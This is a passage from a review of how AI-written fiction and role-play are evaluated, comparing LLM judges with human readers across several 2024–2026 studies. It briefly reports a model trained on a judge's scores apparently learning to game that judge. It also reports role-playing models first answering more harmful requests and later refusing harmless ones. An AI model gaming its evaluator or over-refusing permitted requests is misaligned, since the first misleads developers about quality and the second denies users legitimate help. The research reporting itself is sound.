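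*StoryScope* is also a case where automated scoring did well. On 240 sample questions, the model's answers agreed with people's at an average kappa of 0.84. But Russell and colleagues asked only narrow questions, such as whether a story has subplots, and not whether it is any good. Their results therefore show that AI stories are different but not that they are worse, since many admired writers also explain their themes.

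The difference also depends on which human authors the researchers choose for comparison. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured how much of a book consists of rare phrases that appear in a handful of earlier books. The average was 41.6% for bestsellers with substantial AI text, which is close to the 37.2% for self-published bestsellers with none and far above the 19.1% for books that had won or been nominated for literary awards.

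These percentages come from short stories and may not hold for novels that agents have outlined and revised. But some of the habits would plausibly do more damage in a novel. A narrator who states the moral once, at the end of a 5,000-word story, is a little heavy-handed, but readers will complain of repeated ideas if it happens at the end of each of 18 chapters. A single-track plot is also harder to sustain for 100,000 words than for 5,000.

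More rounds of revision may not fix this if the reviewing models share the drafting model's tastes. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) changed the training instead. They argue that developers teach assistants to be honest and direct, while fiction needs deception, moral ambiguity and unreliable narrators. Their company, Pageshift Entertainment, broke down about 6,000 public-domain books into increasingly detailed plans, then trained a model to go from a prompt to the plan to the original text. The model outperformed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on writing quality, but keeping a whole book consistent remained difficult.

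### Judging a book from five passages

In *Who Wrote the Book?*, Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated 325 fiction and non-fiction books with ten models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The books averaged 49,000 words. The researchers mainly wanted to test methods for identifying which model wrote a text, but they also checked the books' quality.

The researchers first used text statistics. One was the compression ratio, which is how many times smaller a file becomes when a program removes its redundancy. A higher ratio means more repetition. GPT-5.1's books had a ratio of 2.64 and a sample of human books had 2.65, and the researchers took this and similar results as a sign of comparable quality. But the program they used, gzip, only finds strings of characters that repeat within about 32,000 characters, or some 5,500 words. It cannot detect a phrase that returns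 ten chapters later or an idea repeated in different words.

Ten volunteers from the researchers' university then assessed ten of the books, one per model. They read only five randomly sampled passages from each book, answered five questions about each passage, and then answered five about the book overall, all on a scale from 1 to 5. The passages averaged 4.3 for coherence, 4.3 for fluency and 3.6 for engagement. The books overall averaged 3.8 for coherence, 3.3 for complexity and 3.4 for how surprising the ending was, though five random passages gave the volunteers little basis for judging an ending.

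Agreement among the volunteers was low. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.17. Shetty and colleagues attribute this to the subjective nature of the task and the length of the books. They consider most disagreements minor because 70% of ratings were within one point of each other, but two people who ignored the book and picked 3, 4 or 5 at random would be that close 78% of the time. The researchers wanted only some assurance that the text was reasonable, and the scores can support about that much.

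### The cost of reading everything

The obvious remedy is to have people read the books from beginning to end. If each of AutoFiction's 41 books had 100,000 words and three people read each one at 250 words a minute, the reading would take 820 hours, or about 20 weeks of full-time work for one person. At $60 an hour, that would cost $49,200. Generating 41 novels at $120 to $250 each would cost $4,920 to $10,250, so the reading would cost roughly five to ten times as much as the writing.

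The imbalance is even greater with simpler generation. Shetty and colleagues spent about $530 on all 325 of their books, or $1.63 each. Paying one person to read one book at the same hourly rate would cost $196, about 120 times as much.

A developer who wants to know whether a change to the pipeline helped needs people to read novels from both versions, and a new model may make the question obsolete before they finish. Using volunteers on a website avoids paying wages, but the reading takes just as long. Sampling five passages of 1,000 words cuts the reading time from nearly seven hours to 20 minutes, but someone who reads a twentieth of a novel is unlikely to notice that chapter 13 repeats chapter 4.

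## Human and automated judges scoring the same stories

Short stories allow controlled comparisons that novels rarely do. Two hundred stories of 500 words take about as long to read as one novel, so researchers can hide who wrote each story, collect opinions from many people, and ask an LLM judge the same questions. But stories this short don't test whether a writer can sustain a long plot or avoid repetition, both weak points of the AutoFiction novels.

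### Two hundred stories scored blind

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) randomly selected 100 human-written stories from WritingPrompts, a collection from a Reddit forum where users post premises and others write stories for them. They gave 100 other premises from the collection to five models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2), which each wrote 20 stories of 200 to 500 words.

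A total of 115 people rated the stories on 11 dimensions from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), producing 441 sets of ratings, about 2.2 per story. The LLM judge was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. It scored each dimension in a separate prompt so that a high score for fluency, for example, would not affect the score for originality. Neither the people nor the judge received any information about a story's author. The table shows the average scores.

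| Dimension | People, human stories | People, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Effectiveness | 3.32 | 3.48 | 4.61 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Flexibility | 3.04 | 3.23 | 4.34 | 4.98 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
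| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

People rated the two groups of stories similarly. The AI stories scored slightly higher on every dimension except surprise, but only the differences in authenticity and elaboration were statistically significant. The automated judge gave every AI story a perfect score on six dimensions, including originality and overall creativity, so those scores can't be used to rank the models or to tell a model's best story from its worst.

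The automated judge's preference for AI stories varied by dimension. On overall creativity, it rated them 0.10 points higher, close to the 0.11 points people gave them, and the judge's difference was statistically significant only because its scores hardly varied. On novelty, it rated them 0.70 points higher, while people rated them 0.15 points higher.

Tutone and colleagues also checked whether the judge at least ranked the human-written stories as people did. Kendall's tau was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for overall creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The correlation was not statistically significant for surprise, effectiveness, novelty or usefulness.

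These correlations would probably be higher with more readers, because the average of two ratings is only a rough estimate of what readers in general think. Suppose any two readers' scores correlate at 0.2. The average of two readers then has a reliability of 2 × 0.2 / (1 + 0.2) = 0.33. Even a judge that matched general opinion exactly would correlate with that average at only √0.33 = 0.58, which corresponds to a tau of about 0.39. Against that limit, 0.31 is quite good, but 0.01 is very poor unless readers barely agreed on what surprised them.

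Translation and the wording of the judge's prompt may also have widened the gap between people and the judge. Of the 115 people, 105 were native Italian speakers, and they could read the stories in Italian or English. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human-written stories into Italian, so anyone who chose that version read the model's wording rather than the author's. The judge's prompt defined a 5 as "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence for the aspect". A competent story can show clear evidence of originality without being excellent, so this definition may have pushed scores towards the top, but it doesn't explain why the AI stories got more of the perfect scores.

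Text statistics did no better than the judge. The Creativity Index, which measures how much of a text's wording does not appear in a huge collection of web pages, had a Spearman correlation of 0.07 with people's ratings of creativity. The highest positive correlation for any of the seven statistics was 0.29, between repetitive sentence structure and elaboration.

### Self-preference and the limits of one judge

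The judge's pattern suggests a preference for AI text in general. Tutone and colleagues call it self-preference, but Llama 3.3 wrote none of the stories, and none of the five models that did came from Meta.

The judge may prefer the AI stories because they are more predictable. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the successive words of a text. On all 11 dimensions, the judge tended to give higher scores to stories with lower perplexity. The relationship was strongest for originality and novelty, where one might expect less predictable stories to score higher. Text from one model is probably fairly predictable to another, since developers train them on similar material. But if the AI stories had lower perplexity for this reason, the correlation may only reflect the judge's preference for them, not explain it. A better test would be to have a model reword the human stories without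 changing their plots, then see whether the judge's scores rise and people's do not.

Results from a single judge are also weak evidence about LLM judges in general. The judge, Llama 3.3, is older than all five writing models, and the researchers chose it partly because it was open and cheap to run. They note that the strongest commercial models often agree with people slightly more.

The perfect scores, at least, depend on which model is judging. In *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (Liu, Bahja and Lee, 2026), three open models rated AI-written stories of 4,000 to 8,000 words from 1 to 10 on 14 criteria. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B gave a 10 in 93% of cases, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b most often gave a 7, in 27% of cases. The researchers dropped the Qwen model, but the two remaining judges still agreed poorly (an intraclass correlation of 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement). The study didn't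 compare AI stories with human ones, so it can't show whether the preference for AI text also varies by judge.

### Predicting Reddit votes

LLM judges did much better with stories from the same Reddit forum when Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, asked them to choose between two stories written for the same premise. The test has 2,480 pairs, and the stories average 550 words. A judge is right when it picks the story with more upvotes from Reddit users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right on 73% of pairs, GPT-4.1 on 70%, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on 58%. Guessing would give 50%.

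Upvotes partly measure how many people saw a story. Earlier stories have more time to collect votes, so Fein and colleagues kept only pairs in which the later story had more upvotes. They also required at least ten upvotes per story and a difference of at least 25%. Longer stories won 65% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. A small judge trained without the timing rule levelled off at 65% accuracy. Another, trained with the timing rule but without the length correction, reached 70% and mostly picked the longer story.

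Even after these corrections, votes measure popularity with one audience, which is disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged according to other surveys. The researchers read 50 of the pairs and found that winners often had a twist, a clever punchline or surprising humour. A quiet, sad story may do badly with this audience but well in a literary magazine. People also upvote for social reasons that have little to do with the writing.

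The researchers then trained their own judges on 43,827 older pairs. The most accurate was a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each story a score r and converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The judge gives each story a score and uses the difference between two scores to predict which story will win. If story A scores two points more than story B, its predicted chance of winning is 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the actual winners as probable as possible. This judge was right on 78% of pairs, as was a model trained to answer "A" or "B". Training that kind of model to explain its reasoning before choosing reduced its accuracy to 72%.

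The 73% and 78% figures are hard to assess because individual readers did not judge the same pairs, so there is no human agreement rate to compare them with.

LitBench and the study by Tutone and colleagues set judges different tasks, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Picking the winner in 73% of LitBench's pairs corresponds to a tau of 0.46, twice the 0.23 that the other study found for overall creativity. But LitBench leaves out close contests and uses at least ten votes per story, while the other study uses about two ratings. LitBench also makes judges choose between two stories, so they can't give both full marks.

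All the LitBench test pairs come from a forum for human writers. In a further test, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write 64 stories for each of 40 premises. The trained judge ranked the stories, and 46 people compared the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked story for each premise. They preferred the highest-ranked story 57% of the time and the lowest-ranked 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the untrained judges, did no better than chance on these stories.

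This was a weak result for the trained judge too, because a difference between the best and worst of 64 stories ought to be easy to see. Stories by the same model may differ little in quality, or the judge may have learned differences between Reddit writers that are less useful for comparing one model's stories. Both studies found that LLM judges had difficulty distinguishing AI stories by quality. This matters because developers mostly want judges to score AI text, either to compare models or to train them on the scores.

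### Complete stories of 40,000 words

*LitBench* stories take two minutes to read, but a small comparison in *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) used much longer ones. The paper presents NarraWorld, a memory system that helps a writing agent keep track of its plot and of what each character knows. GPT-5 wrote 15 stories from five openings, using NarraWorld and two alternatives on each opening. Each story had 14 chapters and at least 40,000 words. Four people with backgrounds in narrative analysis read the stories, two per story, which would take a combined 80 hours or more at 250 words a minute.

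The LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored each chapter separately, then a summary of the whole story, and the researchers averaged the results. The table compares its scores with the readers' on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Dimension | Rank correlation, judge and readers (rho) | Average gap, judge and readers | Average gap, reader and reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 0.52 | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| Plot | 0.48 | 6.8 | 7.5 |
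| World and coherence | 0.61 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Style and creativity | 0.38 | 7.6 | 9.0 |
| Following the prompt | 0.68 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 6.2 | 6.5 |

The judge scored the stories an average of 5.7 points higher than the readers did, but its scores were closer to theirs than the two readers' scores were to each other. This is less impressive than it seems, because the readers' average overall scores for the three systems ranged only from 80 to 84.5, so any judge that gave every story a score in the eighties would have come fairly close. If the comparison used the average of the two readers, that also narrowed the gap, because averaging smooths out individual tastes.

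The correlations are a better guide, but with only 15 stories they are very uncertain. The true value behind a rho of 0.55 could be anywhere from about 0 to above 0.8, and the difference between 0.55 overall and 0.38 for style could easily be chance. The order of the dimensions is still plausible, because whether a story follows its prompt is close to a factual question, and readers differed most on style.

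The same paper also compared people and the judge on a more factual task, which was to find contradictions in 36 other stories. Two readers checked each story for 19 types of error. They agreed on 98.4% of their decisions, but kappa was only 0.55, because they nearly always agreed that an error was absent. The readers' final review confirmed five errors. The judge found four of them and raised four false alarms.

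### Expert readers and general readers

How closely an automated judge matches human scores also depends on who the humans are. *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to use experts, adapted a psychological test of creativity into 14 yes-or-no questions about a story, such as whether it speeds up and slows down time in a balanced way. According to Liu and colleagues, the experts agreed moderately on single questions and strongly on the total. When models of the time acted as judges, none of their verdicts correlated positively with the experts'. By 2025, another team's automated version of the test, which compared each story with a reference text, picked the better of two stories up to 75% of the time.

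Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, compared experts with general readers directly. They recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing and paid them $75 for each excerpt of up to 450 words in the style of a famous author, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. Three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did the same task with the same instructions and sample passages. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

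The 28 writers then served as expert readers alongside 516 college-educated general readers, but never judged their own work. Each reader saw a human and an AI excerpt without labels and chose the better one. The paper reports odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger than they were. For instance, an odds ratio of 0.13 means that experts chose the AI excerpt about 27% of the time. The table gives all the results as percentages.

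| How often readers chose the AI excerpt | Experts | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, writing quality | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted models, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned model, writing quality | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned model, closeness to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

When the models were prompted, experts preferred the human writers and general readers preferred the AI. An automated judge that favoured AI text would therefore have looked biased compared with the experts but roughly right compared with the general readers. Experts also agreed with each other more than general readers did. On the quality of prompted text, kappa was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among general readers, which means two experts made the same choice on roughly 77% of pairs and two general readers on only about 55%. Even a judge that matched one general reader perfectly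 would often disagree with another.

The experts were not neutral, because they had written the competing excerpts or studied alongside people who had. They may have recognised and liked the habits of writing programmes, and they may also have recognised AI text. The more confidently a detection program flagged a passage as AI-written, the less often experts chose it. The pattern was much weaker among general readers. After fine-tuning removed most of the clichés and other signs of AI writing, the experts switched to preferring the AI text.

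That reversal is based on only 30 excerpts from the fine-tuned models, each paired with three human ones. A 450-word excerpt is also weak evidence of whether a model could write a novel in the same style, which the researchers say models could not do at the time without human help.

In a larger study from Villanova University, 1,682 general readers each read six stories and rated the AI-written ones 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026). The researchers told participants, sometimes falsely, who had written each story. AI stories did best when readers believed a person had written them, as The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) also reports. In separate experiments described in the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, people enjoyed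 the same text less if they thought AI was involved. Human scores are therefore a fair standard for an automated judge only if the readers don't know who wrote the stories.

### Literary prizes

Outside research studies, some literary prizes use blind judging by juries with reputations to protect. The Nikkei Hoshi Shinichi award, a Japanese prize for science-themed short fiction, accepts work by AI. Under Nikkei's rules, judges receive no personal information about entrants, but the rules don't specify whether judges learn that an entry used AI. For the 2026 award, the organisers classed 491 of 2,107 entries as partly AI-made, up from 93 the year before, according to Nikkei's *日経「星新一賞」グランプリに しゃみずい 氏* (2026). Three of the four winners in the general division had used AI, including the grand prize winner.

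The three winning stories in the AI category used AI to different degrees, according to the writers' disclosures collected in Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature*. In the grand prize winner, *Genome Tower*, AI apparently supplied only the name of a fictional disease. For *Erinnerung*, ChatGPT produced initial material, and the writer corrected its logic, replaced dated phrases and wrote a new ending. The third writer described the process as closer to "choosing" than to "writing". The AI category made up 23% of entries, so three of the four winners is more than one would expect by chance, but the category covers such different uses of AI that the result shows little about how much AI helped.

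A Chinese science fiction competition in 2023 came closer to a test of AI writing. Shen Yang used 66 rounds of prompting to have a model generate a whole story, including its title and the author's pen name. The organiser knew this but didn't tell the judges, who gave the story a second prize. However, 17 other stories also won second prizes, and nearly half of the roughly 200 entries won a prize of some kind.

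In a contest that was harder to win, the 2025 AlphaPolis fantasy award in Japan, a web novel took both the grand prize and the readers' prize. Its author said generative AI had produced a large majority of it. AlphaPolis later cancelled the print edition and changed its rules. Even here, a person chose what to keep and submit, so the prize is evidence about an author working with AI rather than a model working alone.

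These cases are informative because the authors or organisers disclosed the use of AI, whereas accusations are much weaker evidence. Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the 2026 Caine Prize for African Writing with *The Blue Fighter*, and the AI detector Pangram then flagged almost the entire story, according to a report in *The Atlantic* that Yu cites. Kundizeza has denied the accusation and said his family's experiences were a source for the story. The organisers began a review and had announced no finding by October 21.

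A detector's score can't settle such a dispute. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, Pangram flagged none of the human-written excerpts, but a few dozen students at American writing programmes wrote them, and its error rate may differ for other writers. Pangram also missed 97% of the excerpts from fine-tuned models, so a low score would not have cleared Kundizeza either.

The case of Thélyson Orélien is also disputed, though the evidence is different. His debut novel won France's Fnac prize in September 2026 but was removed from contention for the Goncourt prize after allegations that he had used AI. Orélien denied that a machine had generated any sentence. *New literary prize launched for books 'written with AI'* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that his Canadian publisher, Boréal, said on October 21 that it had "confirmed" he used AI in the writing process. According to Yu, Boréal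 relied on an outside review that reportedly found traces of AI in the data attached to his working files, and Boréal still did not know how much AI he had used.

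## Keeping up a role over a long conversation

People ask language models to play characters in games, companion apps and tutoring programs. A developer or user describes the character in a persona, a short text placed before the conversation. Current models can usually produce one convincing reply from a persona. Staying in the role for a hundred exchanges is a long-horizon task, because each reply must fit both the persona and the earlier replies. It is also open-ended, because there are many good replies at each point. For example, a model playing a vampire could describe the character's childhood in many good ways.

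Persona drift is a model's gradual departure from its assigned character, and it can set in early. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of conversation with itself.

### How a session fails when every reply looks fine

*DynSess* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a character who ends every reply to a distressed user with a question, such as "Did something happen?" A judge that sees one reply at a time rates each question as engaging, but the user sees all of them and notices that the character is following a template and not listening.

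Other failures are just as hard to see in a single reply. A detective mentions in round 5 that she can't drive, then drives in round 60. A sharp-tongued innkeeper gets slightly politer with each reply until her sharpness is gone. A smuggler would die for his crew in one scene and betrays them in another, with nothing in between to explain the change. A character may also fail to develop, as when a grieving father learns that his son is alive and stays just as gloomy. In each case the fault lies in how the replies fit together, so a judge that scores them separately and averages the results will miss it.

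### Test questions after a hundred rounds

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, tested how well seven models from 2025 kept to a role for more than 100 rounds, each a user's message and the model's reply. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and small and large versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama-Nemotron. They played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt, the computer HAL 9000 and the office manager Michael Scott. For comparison, each model also held the same conversations with no role.

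Some conversations were interviews about the character's life and opinions, with questions such as "What is your favorite book or author?" The others, which the researchers call goal-oriented, consisted of requests that real people had made to chatbots, such as for a shortbread recipe or a four-day trip to Lyon.

The researchers saved each conversation and cut it at ten points, from the start to the full length. They asked the model the same test questions at each point to compare its answers after no conversation, a short one and a long one. Reusing saved conversations also made the experiment practical. Generating a new 102-round conversation for each of 450 safety questions would take 45,900 replies, not counting the answers themselves, while a saved conversation takes 102.

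The test questions covered the character's personality, knowledge specific to the role, general instructions, and requests that a model should or should not refuse. Another set, IFBench, had requirements a program could check, such as using at least four different coordinating conjunctions. An LLM judge called Atla Selene Mini scored everything except IFBench. It also rated the replies within the conversations from 1 to 5 for style, staying in character, and knowledge of the character's background.

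### What changed with length

All three ratings fell as the conversations went on. Replies in goal-oriented conversations were significantly worse by round 7 and never recovered, while those in interviews became significantly worse only in the final rounds. Each model's personality scores moved away from the character's and towards its own scores without a role. Answers to questions about the character's life and expertise also got worse in both kinds of conversation.

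The models were therefore returning to their default behaviour rather than becoming erratic. A separate analysis that did not use the judge supports this. The researchers used software to find word patterns that distinguished a model's answers in a role from its answers without one. For instance, Gaston's answers contained "Magnificent", while the ordinary answers contained "As an AI". After a full conversation, the software found 41% fewer distinguishing patterns.

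Losing the role improved some other scores. Models playing a role at first followed general instructions less well than models without one, but they caught up during the interview. In goal-oriented conversations, quality rose at first and then fell, even for models with no role, possibly because the topic kept changing.

Safety behavior changed in a similar way. Models playing a role at first answered more harmful requests than the same models without one, but they refused more of them as the conversation got longer. After long interviews, they also refused more harmless requests. Gemma 3 27B, playing Mary Sibley, at first gave advice on staging a massacre for a TV show, but refused after 102 rounds. An evaluator who looked only at refusals of harmful requests would have mistaken the loss of the role for an improvement in safety.

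Larger models drifted less, but even the largest drifted significantly. None of the conversations exceeded the models' context limits, so the role description was still available to them at the end.

The user's messages came from a fixed list, so they never followed up on or reacted to what the character said. The goal-oriented list switches between unrelated subjects and includes the question of how to lose weight three times. The conversations were also longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. The drift matters more for a Socratic tutor, which fails at its job if it starts giving out answers, than for a vampire character, which only loses some charm if it gives a shortbread recipe in an ordinary voice.

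### Where the judge agreed with a person

To check the judge, one of the researchers scored 50 items of each kind, 250 in all.

| What the judge decided | Exact agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an answer was a refusal | 98% | 0.96 |
| Which of two answers to a role-specific question was better | 72% | 0.44 |
| Which of two answers to a general instruction was better | 58% | 0.12 |
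| How well a reply in the conversation fitted the role (1–5) | 64% | – |
| How strongly an answer showed a personality trait (1–5) | 62% | – |

Whether an answer is a refusal is close to a factual question, and the rubric defined a refusal precisely. The general instructions included tasks such as converting a decimal number to binary. The judge compared the model's answer with a reference answer, and often both were right or both were wrong. The judge and the researcher still each had to pick one, and they often picked differently. The judge's instructions were also contradictory. It was not allowed to call both answers good or both bad, but it was also supposed to mark ties and choose Response A.

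Luz de Araujo and colleagues conclude that the low kappa reflects ties, not systematic disagreement. If so, the effect on the results is limited, because picking at random between equally good answers pulls scores towards 50% and makes real differences look smaller but doesn't create a trend. A judge with a steady preference for plain answers, however, could make a model appear to improve as its role faded. Fifty items are too few to rule this out, since the true kappa could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.4. The finding about general instructions is therefore the weakest of the three, while the one about refusals is well supported. The fidelity ratings fall in between, and with only one human rater we can't tell how far two people would have agreed on them.

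### Asking the character the same questions again

Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, measure drift by repeating questions. Before the conversation begins, the model answers a fixed set of probe questions in character, about its concerns, emotions and motivations. It answers them again at intervals as the conversation goes on. An evaluator can put the later questions to a copy of the conversation, so that the original continues as if nobody had asked. An embedding model then turns each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for answers of similar meaning, and the drift at turn t is:

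drift = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ))

Here A₀ is the first answer, Aₜ is the answer at turn t, and E is the embedding. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so an unchanged answer has a drift of 0. The method takes little compute and doesn't require a judge.

Luo and Laban used it on conversations between two models, one playing a client and the other an adviser. They changed the conversation history given to each model, labelling its own lines as its own and the other's as its partner's. With GPT-4o mini in both roles, this reduced average drift by 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the type of question. People who read a sample of the transcripts found a much larger effect. They found "echoing", in which one speaker takes on the other's role, in 82% of the sampled conversations before the change and in none after it. The probes may understate this failure because a model can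 still describe its character correctly when asked, even if it sounds like its partner the rest of the time.

An LLM judge made the opposite mistake. After the change, it flagged echoing in 3% to 24% of conversations, depending on which models were talking, although people found none.

The probe method also counts every change as drift. For example, a model might play Marta, a lighthouse keeper who blames her brother for their father's drowning. When first asked what she wants most, Marta says she wants her family to leave her in peace. Over sixty exchanges, the user, playing her brother, shows her letters proving that he warned their father about the storm and was ignored. When asked again, Marta says she wants her brother to stay for the winter. The method might give her a drift score of 0.4, although this change is the point of the story.

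Suppose instead that the model slips out of the role and answers that it wants to help the user with anything they need. The drift could again be 0.4. If the letters don't affect Marta and she repeats her first answer word for word, she gets a drift of 0, the best possible score.

Some of the character descriptions in *Persistent Personas?* also include change over time. Lestat, for example, is described as evolving from selfish and hedonistic to more compassionate, yet the study compares each character with one fixed personality profile. This would matter in a story, but it makes little difference in an interview, where nothing happens to the character.

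*EvolvingWorld* (Zong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) simulates the worlds of novels, with characters who are supposed to change. A character's mood can shift quickly, but personality changes only after evidence has accumulated, and until then the system keeps weak signs of change in a separate record. To build the training data, the researchers looked ahead in each book. If an idle student reflects after a failure, for example, a later scene of sustained effort confirms that the student has really changed. An evaluator could apply the same idea to drift by asking a judge which events, if any, explain each change in the answers, though the judge would have to understand the characters to do this.

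### Whether a judge can tell who is speaking

*PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a basic part of that understanding. A model read two consecutive lines of dialogue, was told who spoke the first, and had to choose who spoke the second from four candidates, each with a detailed profile. Most of the 28,565 items came from English novels, with smaller sets from Chinese screenplays and from videos in which experts explain a subject to people at five levels of knowledge. For the novels and screenplays, the researchers selected incorrect candidates whose profiles resembled the real speaker's.

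People were right 90.8% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 68.8%, and most models scored between 40% and 60%. Extra training on role-play data didn't improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Models trained to reason at length did better than others.

The gap is probably smaller on ordinary dialogue. The researchers dropped every item on which another model, Qwen-max, gave the right speaker more than 50% confidence, so the remaining dialogue was hard for at least one strong model. They did not remove the items that people found hard. A judge of role-play also normally sees much more than two lines and already knows which ones belong to the character. It still needs to notice when a line no longer sounds like the character, and a judge that confuses similar characters may not.

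### Scoring the whole session

In the system built by Zhang and colleagues, a model plays the user, and the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reads the complete conversation. It scores four dimensions, each with its own rubric of faults and merits that appear only over several replies, such as a fading voice, a repeated sentence pattern, or a return to a detail from much earlier. The judge first lists the criteria that apply, then software calculates the score:

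score = baseline + sum of the weights of the criteria found

Merits have positive weights and faults have negative ones, and the final score can't go below 1 or above 5. For example, with a baseline of 3, a fault worth −1 and a merit worth 0.5 would give 2.5. The researchers used sessions scored by people to help set the weights.

To test the judge, three annotators held 50-turn conversations with five models in eight roles and scored the models. The table shows the share of model pairs that each version of the judge ranked in the same order as the annotators did.

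| Dimension | Whole session, with rubric | Whole session, no rubric | Reply by reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive ability | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Human-likeness | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Role consistency | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Contextual coherence | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

On interactive ability, the reply-by-reply judge put most pairs in the wrong order, which is worse than the 0.5 that guessing would give. We'd expect this if it rewarded habits that become tiresome over a session. Five models make only ten pairs, so smaller differences in the table mean little. The judge agreed best with people on sessions of about ten turns and slightly less on longer ones, so these results don't show that it could assess a hundred rounds.

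In a larger comparison, annotators and the judge both scored ten systems, each continuing conversations in 100 roles for ten turns. Two were versions of the researchers' own model, DynSess-Character. The researchers trained both with the help of the judge's scores, using methods they call DSPO and GSRPO.

| System | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-pro-character | 3.38 | 3.96 |
| DynSess-Character (DSPO) | 3.37 | 4.28 |
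| DynSess-Character (GSRPO) | 3.35 | 4.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.31 | 4.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.24 | 4.35 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.21 | 4.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.17 | 4.12 |
| Qwen-plus-character | 3.01 | 3.66 |
| MiniMax-M2-HER | 2.99 | 3.23 |
| Coser 70B | 2.96 | 2.87 |

The judge put 35 of the 45 pairs of systems in the same order as people did, a Kendall's tau of 0.56. It clearly separated the bottom three systems from the rest, but among the top seven it got only 11 of 21 pairs right, about the same as guessing. People's scores for those seven were close together, so some of their order may be chance too. Still, the judge ranked Doubao, the system people scored highest, last of the seven.

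Zhang and colleagues attribute the high scores of models like Claude to self-preference. That can't mean a preference for the judge's own family, since the judge is a Gemini model and ranked Gemini 3 Pro below Claude, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek. The GSRPO version shows another danger, because the judge also scored the new conversations it repeatedly held during training. It received the judge's highest overall score. The judge gave it 4.50 for human-likeness, while people gave it 3.25. The researchers suspect that it learned to produce what this particular judge scores highly.

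Comparing sessions directly may avoid some problems with scores. *CPO* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents CharacterArena, a framework in which two models play the same role with the same simulated user and a judge picks the better conversation. Ye, Wang and colleagues also found that scoring several replies together, instead of one at a time, raised agreement with people by up to 20%. But in the test with five models, Zhang and colleagues found that CharacterArena ordered only 53% to 60% of pairs the same way the annotators did.

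### Difficult players

*Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests a different role, the narrator of an interactive story. The narrator describes the world, responds to the player's actions, and steers the story towards required events. The benchmark has 100 stories based on film synopses. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acts as a difficult player who tries to skip ahead, accuses people without evidence, and tests what the story's world permits.

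After each reply from the narrator, an auditing model checks whether the reply conflicts with a running list of established facts, the rules of the plot, or the player's action. The narrator may block the player's action but not ignore it. If a second check confirms a conflict, the run ends. Otherwise, it continues until the narrator has met all the story's goals or reached 100 turns.

GPT-5.2 did best of the six models, but only 42% of its stories were still free of conflict after 20 turns. If the risk were the same at every turn, about 4% of replies would fail. An evaluator who sampled single replies would find about 96% of them acceptable, even though most players would meet a contradiction within 20 turns. The most common failures were conflicts with established facts, such as placing a character in a doorway when he was still on a bridge.

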